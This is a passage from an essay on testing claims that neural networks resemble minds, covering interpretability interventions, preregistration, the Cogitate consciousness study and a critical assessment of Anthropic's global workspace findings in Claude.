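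Sutter and colleagues also showed that a program can learn such mappings in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences that mention two people, one of whom gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. With a flexible mapping, the IIA was 100% even for models with random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the mapping could still match them to the algorithm.

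A comparison with random networks would have exposed these matches at once. The usual held-out test did not, because the 100% score came from new sentences that used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested the mapping on sentences with new names, it failed. The mapping had evidently learned something about particular names, much as a probe can memorise a label for each word.

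Restricting the mapping also helps. With rotations alone, the 410-million-weight model matched the algorithm well only after it had learned the task, as one would expect if the match reflected something learned. Sutter and colleagues favor this interpretation but admit they can't justify it formally. The match score with a rotation was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the rotation itself may have supplied part of the solution.

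*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, proposes taking the restrictions from linguistic theory so that they are explicit and can be refuted. A cognitive theory could also supply them if it specified in advance which inputs should share a value of the variable. A claim that holds up under a restricted mapping, on new words and in a comparison with random networks is substantive. Other explanations may also fit, so the researcher should run the same search for at least one rival algorithm.

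### Training a model to predict the brain badly

Interventions can also test whether a network's match with the brain affects what it can do. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity poorly and then tested them on more than 200 language tasks. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model, with fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio programme.

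During training, the model had to keep predicting words in the stories while a second output learned to predict the brain recordings from the model's activations. Training adjusted the second output to improve this prediction but adjusted the rest of the model to make it worse, so the model learned to drop whatever the brain prediction relied on. A control model went through the same procedure with the brain recordings in shuffled order. Merlin and Toneva compared only pairs of models in which the brain match had fallen significantly but word prediction had not changed significantly.

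The control models beat the misaligned ones significantly more often than the reverse. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on *Harry Potter* ($p = 0.055$) and was inconsistent on the radio stories, where the training had also reduced the brain match less. These results are counts of how often one model significantly beat the other, so they don't show how large the harm was. Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match with the brain is necessary for a model to keep its linguistic competence.

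The conclusion is too strong, because a brain match is a relation between activations and a recording, not a part of the network that can be removed. Training can weaken the match only by removing information that predicts the recording, including grammar and sentence length, which the benchmark also tests. A model that loses this information should do worse on the benchmark whether or not it matters that brains also carry it.

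The benchmark also relies on probes, so a lower score may reflect the loss of properties that the model never used. The misaligned models still predicted words about as well as the controls, which suggests that their predictions didn't depend on much of what they had lost, at least for these stories.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the brain better. These models beat the controls in every setting, but they didn't consistently beat the original models. They may therefore have beaten the controls partly because the reversed training harmed the controls.

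Shuffled scans control well for the training procedure but not for the loss of useful information. They correspond to nothing in the text, so training against them does little to remove any particular information from the model. A better control would train a model to lose the same amount of information, but of a kind that predicts some other signal related to the text, such as readers' eye movements. If this control did as much harm, the brain recordings would only have been one way of finding useful information about language. If removing the information that predicts brain recordings did clearly more harm, Merlin and Toneva would have much better evidence that the match itself matters.

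## Preregistering the comparison

A researcher running an intervention has as many choices to make as one measuring a correlation, such as which directions to remove, how large a change to make and which random changes to use for comparison. To preregister a study, a researcher writes down these choices, the hypothesis and the criteria for success before seeing the results, and deposits a dated copy in a public archive such as the Open Science Framework. Readers can then tell which analyses the researcher had planned. This makes it harder to pick one favourable analysis out of many, or to present a hypothesis that came from the results as a prediction.

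Registered reports, unlike preregistration alone, help prevent studies from going unpublished because they found nothing. The researcher submits the study plan to a journal before collecting data, and if reviewers approve it, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researcher follows the plan. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, point out that the parapsychologist Martin Johnson had started a version of it in the mid-1970s at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*.

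### Does it work?

The clearest evidence comes from *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021), which looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is too high to be a fair picture of research, because researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect. Even if every hypothesis were true, only about 80% of such studies would support their hypotheses. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap the format caused, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

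The evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* cites two comparisons in which preregistered studies, some of them registered reports, had fewer positive results than other studies (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). In the first, the median effect was also less than half as large. However, the paper's own comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects, although the preregistered studies had larger samples. One possible reason is that a plan restrains researchers only if somebody compares it with the finished paper. Journals have to do this for registered reports but often leave it to readers for other papers.

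### Looking first and registering afterwards

A psychologist's data usually don't exist until the experiment is over, so a plan dated before the experiment is good evidence that the psychologist hadn't seen the data. But anyone can query a public network at any time, at little cost. The computing for *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), which tested language models on hundreds of questions from each of several benchmarks, cost less than five dollars. A researcher could run a whole study in an afternoon, keep the analysis that worked and register it the next morning. Even a genuine date on the plan would therefore be no evidence that the researcher hadn't seen the results.

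A match that arose by chance will pass every time the researcher repeats the registered analysis on the same sentences and recordings, because a network with fixed weights produces the same activations whenever it receives the same sentences. On new data, a chance match would pass only 5% of the time.

*Registered reports in forensic science* explains that when data already exist, the registered-report format requires researchers to submit their plan before looking at the data. Nobody can verify that a researcher has not already examined a public network, so journals have to rely on the researcher's word. Some researchers disclose what they knew beforehand. The registration for *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* stated that its authors had seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reports that its plan was not blind to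 the direction of the pattern it tested. Readers can use such disclosures to judge how far to discount the result, but a test is more convincing if it depends on something the researcher could not have seen.

The simplest way to preregister the comparison is to explore on one model and register the test for another, preferably one that is still unreleased. The plan must specify which new model will count, or the researcher can wait for a favourable one. A match in the new model is unlikely to be luck, but it could still come from a confound. For example, two models trained on similar text both have information about word length, which could produce the match in each.

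Researchers can also hold back the stimuli. The safest set of stimuli is one that doesn't exist yet at registration. For example, a registered script could use the numbers from a future lottery draw to pick sentences from a large collection.

Brain recordings are much easier to hide than networks. A laboratory could publish its recordings for most of the sentences and withhold the rest, then score the predictions that other groups send in. Machine-learning competitions have long worked this way. The laboratory should limit how often each group can submit, because groups can learn a little about the hidden data from every score.

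Timestamps on code prevent a less noticeable kind of change, where someone edits the script but the plan stays the same. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* froze its plan on 26 October 2026 and recorded each script's hash, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file. The analysis stops if a script no longer matches its hash. But the repository isn't public, so outsiders can't yet check the date. Publishing the plan's hash on the day of the freeze would have solved this without revealing the plan.

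Some analyses will still be unplanned, and a paper should label them as such. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of how language models handle intermediate values in arithmetic, labels every analysis. "Pre-registered" means that the researchers froze the thresholds before the run. "Rule before running" means that they added the analysis later but decided how to interpret its result before seeing it. Exploratory and pilot analyses have their own labels.

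### Current practice in machine learning

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that predictive modeling needs preregistration even though researchers test their models on held-out data. In a study they cite of how widely social media posts spread, a model predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts with almost 100% accuracy, mainly because few posts get that many. The same type of model, using the same data, explained only about 35% of the variance in the number of re-posts. Both results came from held-out data, but a researcher could still have tried both tasks and published only the more impressive result.

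Their template has two parts. Before training, the researcher records the question, the outcome, the input features, the test data, the measure of success and the baselines. After training but before testing, the researcher records the final model, any changes of plan and whether anyone has already used the test data. When comparing a network with a brain, the researcher would complete the second part after choosing the layer and before opening the held-out recordings.

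Hofman and colleagues tried the template on six doctoral students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Five saw benefits in it. But when interviewers asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three described steps that involved going back to the test data, so filling in the template evidently doesn't guarantee that people understand why it matters.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers accepted papers before the experiments were run, so the papers were registered reports. Crüwell and Evans published a preregistration template in 2021 for psychologists who fit cognitive models to data.

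A few recent studies of language models have preregistered their analyses, and the most encouraging part is that they report negative and inconclusive results. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* required a gain of 8.25 points on one set of mathematics problems, found 6.4 and reported the outcome as "unclear". Without a written threshold, a researcher could easily have presented that gain as a success. The paper reports another analysis as unscorable because it failed its own sanity check. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines the automatic scoring of explanations for a network's units, lists two of its preregistered outcomes as "not shown" and "not resolved".

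*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) preregistered a comparison between small language models and young children, who tend to assume that a new word refers to an object whose name they don't yet know. After running a pilot, the researchers predicted that the models would do the opposite and favour a word that had already appeared. The main hypothesis required this effect to be significant in all nine combinations of training conditions. The effect weakened in models that were better at predicting text, but it never reversed. Because the plan set out what the childlike pattern would look like, the models' failure to show it is informative.

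### A sample plan

The plan below tests whether part of a language model plays the role of a global workspace. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's main advocates, write that most processing is non-conscious, including sentence parsing. Only a small subset of information is globally available at any moment, and people can report it, remember it for a while, connect it with other ideas and apply it to any problem. The plan includes a question for each of these four uses and takes grammar as the automatic process for comparison.

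| Item | What the researcher registers |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Changing what the workspace holds changes the answers to all four questions but not the grammar |
| Model | The first open-weight model with at least seven billion weights that a developer not used in the pilot releases after registration, provided it gets 90% of each kind of question right |
| Directions | A set covering at most 5% of the layer's dimensions, fitted on passages about colours, animals and places |
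| Layer | The one in the middle third of the network where swaps work best on those same passages |
| Test stimuli | 400 pairs of new passages that differ only in mentioning one coin or three; a colleague writes them and keeps them until the layer and directions are final |
| Questions | How many coins are there? The same after an unrelated paragraph. How many if two more arrive? Are there enough for a sweet that costs two? |
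| Grammar test | Whether the model continues "the coin" or "the coins" with "was" or "were" |
| Intervention | Copy the activations along the chosen directions from one passage of a pair into the other |
| Measure | The share of swaps that produce the answer belonging to the other passage: $f$ is the lowest share among the four questions, $v$ the share for grammar |
| Exclusions | Any pair on which the unaltered model makes a mistake |
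| Nulls | 99 sets of random directions carrying the same variance, each scored by $f - v$ |
| Supports the claim | $f \geq 50\%$, $v \leq 10\%$, and at most four random sets match the real one |
| Counts against it | $f < 25\%$, or $v \geq f/2$, or five or more random sets match the real one |
| Anything else | Unresolved |

The two passages in a pair always call for different answers, so a swap that does nothing scores zero. The smallest effect that counts is 50%, because directions that control fewer than half the answers are hardly "globally available". Another researcher might prefer 40%, but preregistration fixes the threshold before anyone sees the result. With 400 pairs, the standard error of a rate near 50% is 2.5 points, so the test can easily distinguish 50% from 25%. If four of the 99 random sets score at least as high as the tested directions, $p = (1+4)/(1+99) = 0.05$.

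The directions are fitted on colours, animals and places because swaps using directions fitted on number could work without any workspace. The model might have a separate representation of number that all four questions use, and directions fitted on number would capture it. Swaps using directions fitted on other subjects should change the number only if the model keeps different kinds of content in a shared place.

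Even a clear pass would not rule out one rival explanation, which is that the model has a general store of meanings, separate from grammar, that holds everything in the passage at once. To rule that out, the researcher would have to register another prediction, such as a limit on how many items the directions can carry. The researcher should also state in the plan what happens if no suitable model appears within a year. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* listed "premise not met" in advance as a possible result.

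After a failure, a defender of the theory could still argue that a workspace ought to influence grammar too. It is best to raise that objection before the test, which is a good reason for defenders and critics to write the plan together.

### The Cogitate study

In an adversarial collaboration, rival theorists agree in advance on an experiment and on what each possible result would mean. The Cogitate Consortium ran the best-known example, which tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly amplifies and broadcasts it in a burst of activity called ignition. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and its advocates expect to find consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex.

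Advocates of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed with neutral researchers on the predictions and the criteria for passing, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. In the experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while neutral teams recorded their brain activity with fMRI, MEG or electrodes inside the skull. For fMRI and MEG, the teams refined the analysis on a third of the data, added the refined analysis to the preregistration and then ran it on the other two thirds.

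| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a classifier read what a person sees? | In the prefrontal cortex too | Best at the back; the front adds nothing | Faces versus objects in both places; orientation reliably only at the back |
| What happens while an image stays on? | Ignition at the front when it appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back throughout | Some sustained activity at the back; at the front, a response only when the image appeared |
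| Which areas synchronise? | The front with areas that respond to faces or objects, briefly | Early visual areas with those same areas, throughout | Neither, on the preregistered measure |

The missing second ignition is the most serious result for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. The analysis could detect such a pattern and found it at ten electrodes elsewhere. Prefrontal electrodes also responded strongly when the same images appeared. The missing synchrony is the most serious result for integrated information theory, but it is weaker evidence because only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. An exploratory analysis with another measure did find brief links to the prefrontal cortex, as workspace theory predicts. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh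 the evidence.

The theorists kept their theories. Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of workspace theory, replied that people may not have consciously noticed the images disappear, because the disappearance didn't matter for their task. He also argued that any physiologist would expect sustained activity at the back of the brain, whichever theory is true. The second argument is strong, because a prediction that both theories make can't favour either one. The first may be right, but it abandons the agreed design's assumption that people experienced each image for as long as it was visible. Preregistration can't stop a theorist from abandoning an assumption, but it makes the change visible to everyone. An experiment in which the disappearance matters to the participants could test his first argument.

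Advocates of integrated information theory blamed the shortage of electrodes and objected that the final analysis had relaxed the registered rule for selecting them. Ferrante and colleagues report that a stricter selection gave similar results.

After the consortium announced its first results in 2023, more than 100 academics started a harsher dispute by accusing integrated information theory of being pseudoscience. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) argues that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined the accusation in the same journal. In *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (Nautilus, 2025), Seth called it unwarranted but also criticized the theory's defenders.

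Seth notes that the Cogitate study tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, not the theory's core claims. This limits what the study can show about neural networks. A language model has no prefrontal cortex, so a claim that it contains a workspace relies on global workspace theory's account of broadcasting, which the study didn't test directly.

The same problem can arise with any prediction that several theories share. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue that a failed adversarial test counts against a class of prediction rather than a particular theory. For example, some theories that explain consciousness by the brain's representation of its own states also predict conscious content in the prefrontal cortex, so the failure to find orientation there counts against them as well. Newer collaborations are trying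 other methods. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Another consortium will weigh all its registered predictions with a Bayesian scheme chosen in advance, according to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*.

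### Vague theories and slow discovery

Preregistration can't repair a vague theory, as its critics say. If a researcher registers the prediction that "the model broadcasts information" and any transformer would pass, the test is still a bad one. Hofman and colleagues concede that people can preregister a poor measure as easily as a good one. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that even if every finding in psychology replicated, the field might still only collect disconnected results.

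But writing a plan can reveal that a theory is vague. The hardest entry to write in the sample plan is the result that would count against the claim. A researcher who can't write that entry learns, before spending money on an experiment, that the claim isn't ready to test. Several students in Hofman and colleagues' trial had a milder version of this problem when they struggled to say how they would fill in missing survey answers.

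The other common objection is that preregistration slows discovery. One of the six students worried that it would limit creativity. Another feared that it would have prevented an earlier analysis that led to insights about transformers, then realised that the analysis was exploratory and would not have needed a plan. As *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) explains, a preregistered study can still include unplanned analyses. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and no less novel or creative.

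Registered reports take time because a journal has to find reviewers before the work can start. A timestamped plan needs nobody's approval, and a researcher who has explored an old model for months can often run the registered test on a new one in a day. Preregistration is harder with brain recordings. A laboratory that has scanned only ten people can hardly spare the data from three of them, so small studies may have to explore with all their data and leave the registered test to another laboratory.

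## A worked assessment: the global workspace claim about Claude

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's language model Claude has a counterpart of the global workspace, which some neuroscientists think is responsible for conscious thought. The evidence in their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), is stronger than the evidence for most claims of this kind because it comes mainly from interventions. But some of the findings are what one would expect of any capable language model.

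In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processors. Bernard Baars, who originated the theory, proposed that these processors handle vision, language, movement and other tasks in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe two signs of this broadcast in the brain. One is ignition, the sudden burst of activity that the Cogitate study looked for. It begins about a quarter of a second after a stimulus strong enough to notice and spreads widely, whereas a weaker stimulus causes only a brief local response. The other is limited capacity, which is why people absorbed in one task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

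Global workspace theory concerns access, meaning which information a person can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, which is a separate and much disputed question.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for activations that Claude could put into words. A small change to the activations in one layer passes through the later layers and alters the last one, from which the model chooses its next token. The table of these effects, one entry for each pair of dimensions, is called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it:

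$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\; i\le j}{\operatorname{mean}}\; \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial h_{\ell,i}}.$$

Here $h_{\ell,i}$ is the vector in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $i$, and $z_j$ is the vector in the last layer at the same token or any later one. The average covers 1,000 pieces of text $p$, each 128 tokens long.

Averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from an effect that appears in only one context. Suppose one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in each of 1,000 texts, while another raises it by 5 in one text and has no effect in the rest. The averages are 0.5 and 0.005, so the lens picks out the first direction.

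To read an activation vector, the researchers skip the remaining layers and apply the average instead:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the model's own table for turning the last layer into a score for each token. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations dispose the model to say, now or later.

Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these vectors can usually reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be written as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. Even 25 vectors chosen from a whole vocabulary will fit part of any activation by chance, so the researchers subtracted the fit of an equally large set of random directions.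 After this correction, the J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

### What the paper claims

On the ladder from predicting data to sharing a mechanism, this is mainly a claim about role. Gurnee and colleagues write that the J-space does many of the jobs of a workspace but shares only some of its architecture, which is more modest than their title. They test five functional properties:

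- The model can report what is in the J-space.
- It can bring content into the J-space on request.
- It uses the J-space for silent reasoning.
- Many different operations can use the same content.
- Routine processing mostly bypasses the J-space.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offers a rival explanation in one of three commentaries that Anthropic invited and published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He argues that a model that reasons in several steps before producing a word has to store the intermediate results, and that if many parts of the network need the same concept, keeping it in one consistent direction is efficient. He therefore expected some kind of shared working memory before he saw the paper.

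If Nanda is right, several of the five properties would probably appear in any good language model, whether or not it had a workspace in the neuroscientists' sense. Those properties would be good evidence for a shared memory but would do little to distinguish it from a global workspace. Ignition, a tight bottleneck and separate specialised processors would distinguish the two much better.

### Reportability was the search criterion

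In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport and then named it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the soccer and rugby directions, the model's answer was "Rugby".

This was to be expected, because the researchers had selected those directions for their effect on the model's output. They then tested concept representations obtained without the lens, by averaging activations. Only 6–7% of the variance in these representations lay in the J-space. Swapping that part brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5%. But the split assigns the directions that best promote words to the J-space part, so much of the gap also results from how the representations were split.

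In a related experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the "lightning" direction while it was reading the prompt. The model named lightning only when it had to identify the thought. That timing is new information, because nothing in the lens guarantees it, but the model's ability to report the word still can't count as a discovery.

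### Thinking about oranges on request

To test control, the researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared at the top of the lens, although the sentence had nothing to do with fruit. When they asked it to work out $3^2-2$ instead, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". Without such instructions, the target word almost never appeared.

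As a stricter baseline, some prompts mentioned the concept or the sum without telling the model to think about it. On these two tasks, the target appeared nearly as often as when the model was told to think about it. Telling the model not to think about the target made little difference. Only telling it that the target was irrelevant lowered the rate well below that of a bare mention. The model can therefore suppress some content, but most of what looks like deliberate concentration could be priming by the words in the prompt.

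Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python made "python" appear more strongly in the lens, but barely changed the reading of a Python probe with its J-space part removed. Real Python code did change that reading. This shows that the instruction affected the J-space without making the model process the code as Python. It doesn't rule out priming, since the instruction contains the word "Python".

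### Swapping a step of the reasoning

The best evidence comes from conclusions that depend on an unspoken step. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens before it answers. The researchers measured how much of the activation lies along the spider and ant directions, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. For example, if the amounts were 3 for spider and 0.2 for ant, they became 0.2 and 3. After the swap, Claude answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

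Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens finds directions that make the model say "spider" or "ant", so the method doesn't guarantee that swapping them will also change the number of legs the model gives.

One simple explanation is that the spider direction already partly encodes the answer, "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals worked earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth, which is hard to explain if both swaps acted through the answer.

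The researchers also built probes for the unspoken step from ordinary activations and split each probe into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part explained only about 10–15% of a probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's effect fell to 6% when they also held the concept's J-space activity at its normal level, so that the swap couldn't act through it.

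A swap can succeed through a dormant pathway, so it helps that a removal experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

### One France for every question

If the J-space broadcasts its contents, a single swap should affect many operations. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers about the capital, language and continent to match. The full test covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words.

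The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%), but the rate varied widely by subject. It succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Without the countries, the success rate was 24%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total number of successes to 101.

Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. They suggest that the model either handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions the lens misses. Either could be true, but they proposed both explanations after seeing the result. Both also need to fit their other experiments, where numbers appeared in the lens during arithmetic and swapping them changed answers about the length of a line. The country result is impressive, but it doesn't yet show that the J-space broadcasts whatever it contains.

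### What works without the J-space

The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it read the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The results were similar for all eight passages.

Every word of the passage is a clue to its language, so the model may have continued in Spanish because it had plenty of other evidence. A second experiment avoids part of this problem. Language models track a line's length to break it in the right place. While Claude did this, no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked Claude for the length, numbers appeared, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

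The same swap did not affect where the model broke the line, but that adds little, because exchanging two numbers changes almost nothing if neither is present. The informative result is that the model used the length even though it did not appear in the lens, and that the length did appear there when a question required it.

The researchers also removed the strongest J-lens directions during 14 tasks. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge sentiment and find answers in a text after even the heaviest removal. Its summaries, translations, analogies, trivia answers and sonnets fell well below the level of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Removal impaired its mathematics much less when it could write out its steps.

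This result is a single dissociation. Most of the tasks the model can still do involve picking or copying an answer, and many kinds of damage might spare that ability while ruining the model's ability to write a sonnet. Random removals served as a control for two-step questions and ordinary text, but the main comparison for the 14 tasks is with a smaller model, not with random damage of equal size.

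The argument also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model's processing could be defined as "automatic" if it doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, the prediction that automatic tasks survive removal of the J-space can't fail. They admit they can't say in advance whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space. For example, they class one-step factual recall as automatic, yet trivia scores fell when the J-space was removed.

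### Baselines, variants and unplanned choices

The paper has better controls than most comparisons between networks and minds. Besides random directions, the researchers used random sets of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, as controls. When they disabled the 1% of heads that seemed best at relaying J-space content, the model's rate of reporting a planted thought fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

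The next layer also amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. This is weaker evidence of broadcasting, because the lens selects directions that have large effects later in the network. A comparison with an untrained network, whose J-lens vectors would be selected the same way, would help show how much of the amplification comes from training.

The results don't depend on one way of building the lens. The researchers changed the target layer, held attention fixed, counted only present or only future words, and used from one to 1,000 texts. With ten texts, the lens already beat two older methods. One of these, the logit lens, reads an intermediate layer as though it were the last. The logit lens recovered much of the same content in later layers, but removing its directions changed the answers to two-step questions only about half as much as removing the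 newer lens's directions did.

Gurnee and colleagues don't present their tests as preregistered. They describe finding reportable representations first, then being surprised that these also had the other properties. Success meant ranking first in some experiments and in the top five, ten or 25 in others. They call their limit on the number of J-lens vectors "somewhat arbitrary" and describe their choice of where the workspace ends as somewhat post hoc. Such choices could hardly produce a 70% success rate on their own, but they matter for weaker results such as control on request.

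### Dehaene and Naccache's comparison

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They see close parallels in reportability, limited capacity, wide connections, and the division between deliberate and automatic processing. They also point out that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it, which suggests to them that a workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible thought.

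They also list several differences from the brain. The brain's workspace sustains its activity through loops between regions, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. The layers can imitate a loop for a limited number of rounds, and the model can process text it has already produced, but no activity continues once it stops producing text. The theory also predicts that the brain's workspace is a separate population of units, which the J-space is not, though they consider this difference unimportant for a machine.

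The estimate of about 25 active J-lens vectors seems high beside the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. But several vectors can belong to one idea, as "whale", "fish" and "ocean" did after the model had read only "shark". When the model read lists of unrelated words, about six were present across all the workspace layers combined, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were related, nearly a whole family of 80 could appear, including words the model hadn't read yet. The count might also be too low, because the lens misses concepts that have no single-token name. So the J-space is limited, but nobody has measured its capacity in units that allow a comparison with people.

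### Tests added after their questions

Dehaene and Naccache corresponded with the Anthropic team in May and June 2026, while the paper was still changing, and their commentary marks the results that arrived after their first draft. One of these concerns ignition. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They then measured how far the activation had moved from pure country B to pure country A:

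$$s = \frac{(h_{\text{blend}}-h_B)\cdot(h_A-h_B)}{\lVert h_A-h_B\rVert^2}.$$

In early layers, $s$ rose smoothly as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, $s$ stayed near 0 or near 1 and switched abruptly between them. Even for the most ambiguous blends, the model usually settled on one country.

This all-or-none switch is one of the patterns Dehaene and Naccache had asked for. But activity outside the J-space also became all-or-none slightly later, so the switch may be a general property of trained networks. The experiment also tests a choice between two strong candidates, whereas ignition in the brain explains why a weak stimulus fails to enter the workspace at all. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested showing an image at different contrasts, which would test for ignition more directly.

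Their other prediction, that holding two concepts in mind at once would reveal interference, as it should in a system with a narrow bottleneck, failed. When one concept was among the top ten words in the lens, the other was too in 46% of cases, close to the 53% in a shuffled control. Interference did appear when the model had to combine a concept with mental arithmetic. The two then shared a token in only 9% of cases, against 29% in the control, and the answer to the sum appeared in 72% of trials instead of 95%. Dehaene and Naccache mention only the arithmetic result. Under a written plan, these results would have counted as one failed prediction and one unplanned finding.

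The most convincing addition adapts a test of conscious control. The model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say France when it was supposed to name another country. Removing the direction in late layers made the model less likely to say France in both tasks. These results come close to a double dissociation. Removing another concept of the same kind had a significantly smaller effect.

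Analyses that outsiders request are stronger evidence than ones the authors choose after seeing their data, because the outsiders commit to an expectation first, but they are weaker evidence than preregistered tests. Anthropic's team chose the stimuli and measures knowing what the theory predicted, and no public plan specified what would count as failure or how many versions the team could try.

### Is "global workspace" the right name?

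Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, distinguish three claims in their invited commentary. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. The second is that these representations form a unified stream with shared mechanisms, and the strongest is that the stream has the structure global workspace theory describes. They find strong support for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. On the third, they note that the paper doesn't show separate specialised processors for a workspace to connect. They don't object to the name, but want readers to know that it implies less here than it usually does.

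Erik Hoel objects much more strongly. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. A summary in the newsletter *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* quotes his complaint that the researchers "drop most requirements" for a workspace except those that naturally come with reportability.

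Hoel's charge that the claim is "unfalsifiable" is too strong for the experiments, which could fail and sometimes did. Claude's ability to report a concept doesn't imply that swapping the concept of a spider for that of an ant will change its count of legs. Hoel's objection to the name "workspace" is stronger. If a system can lack the processors and loops and still count as a workspace, the definition is broad enough to fit many systems with a shared memory. Nanda is persuaded that Claude has such a memory but has no strong opinion on the analogy with a global workspace, which he considers the paper's least interesting claim. Nearly all the experimental results would stand without the comparison to neuroscience.

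### Tests on other models

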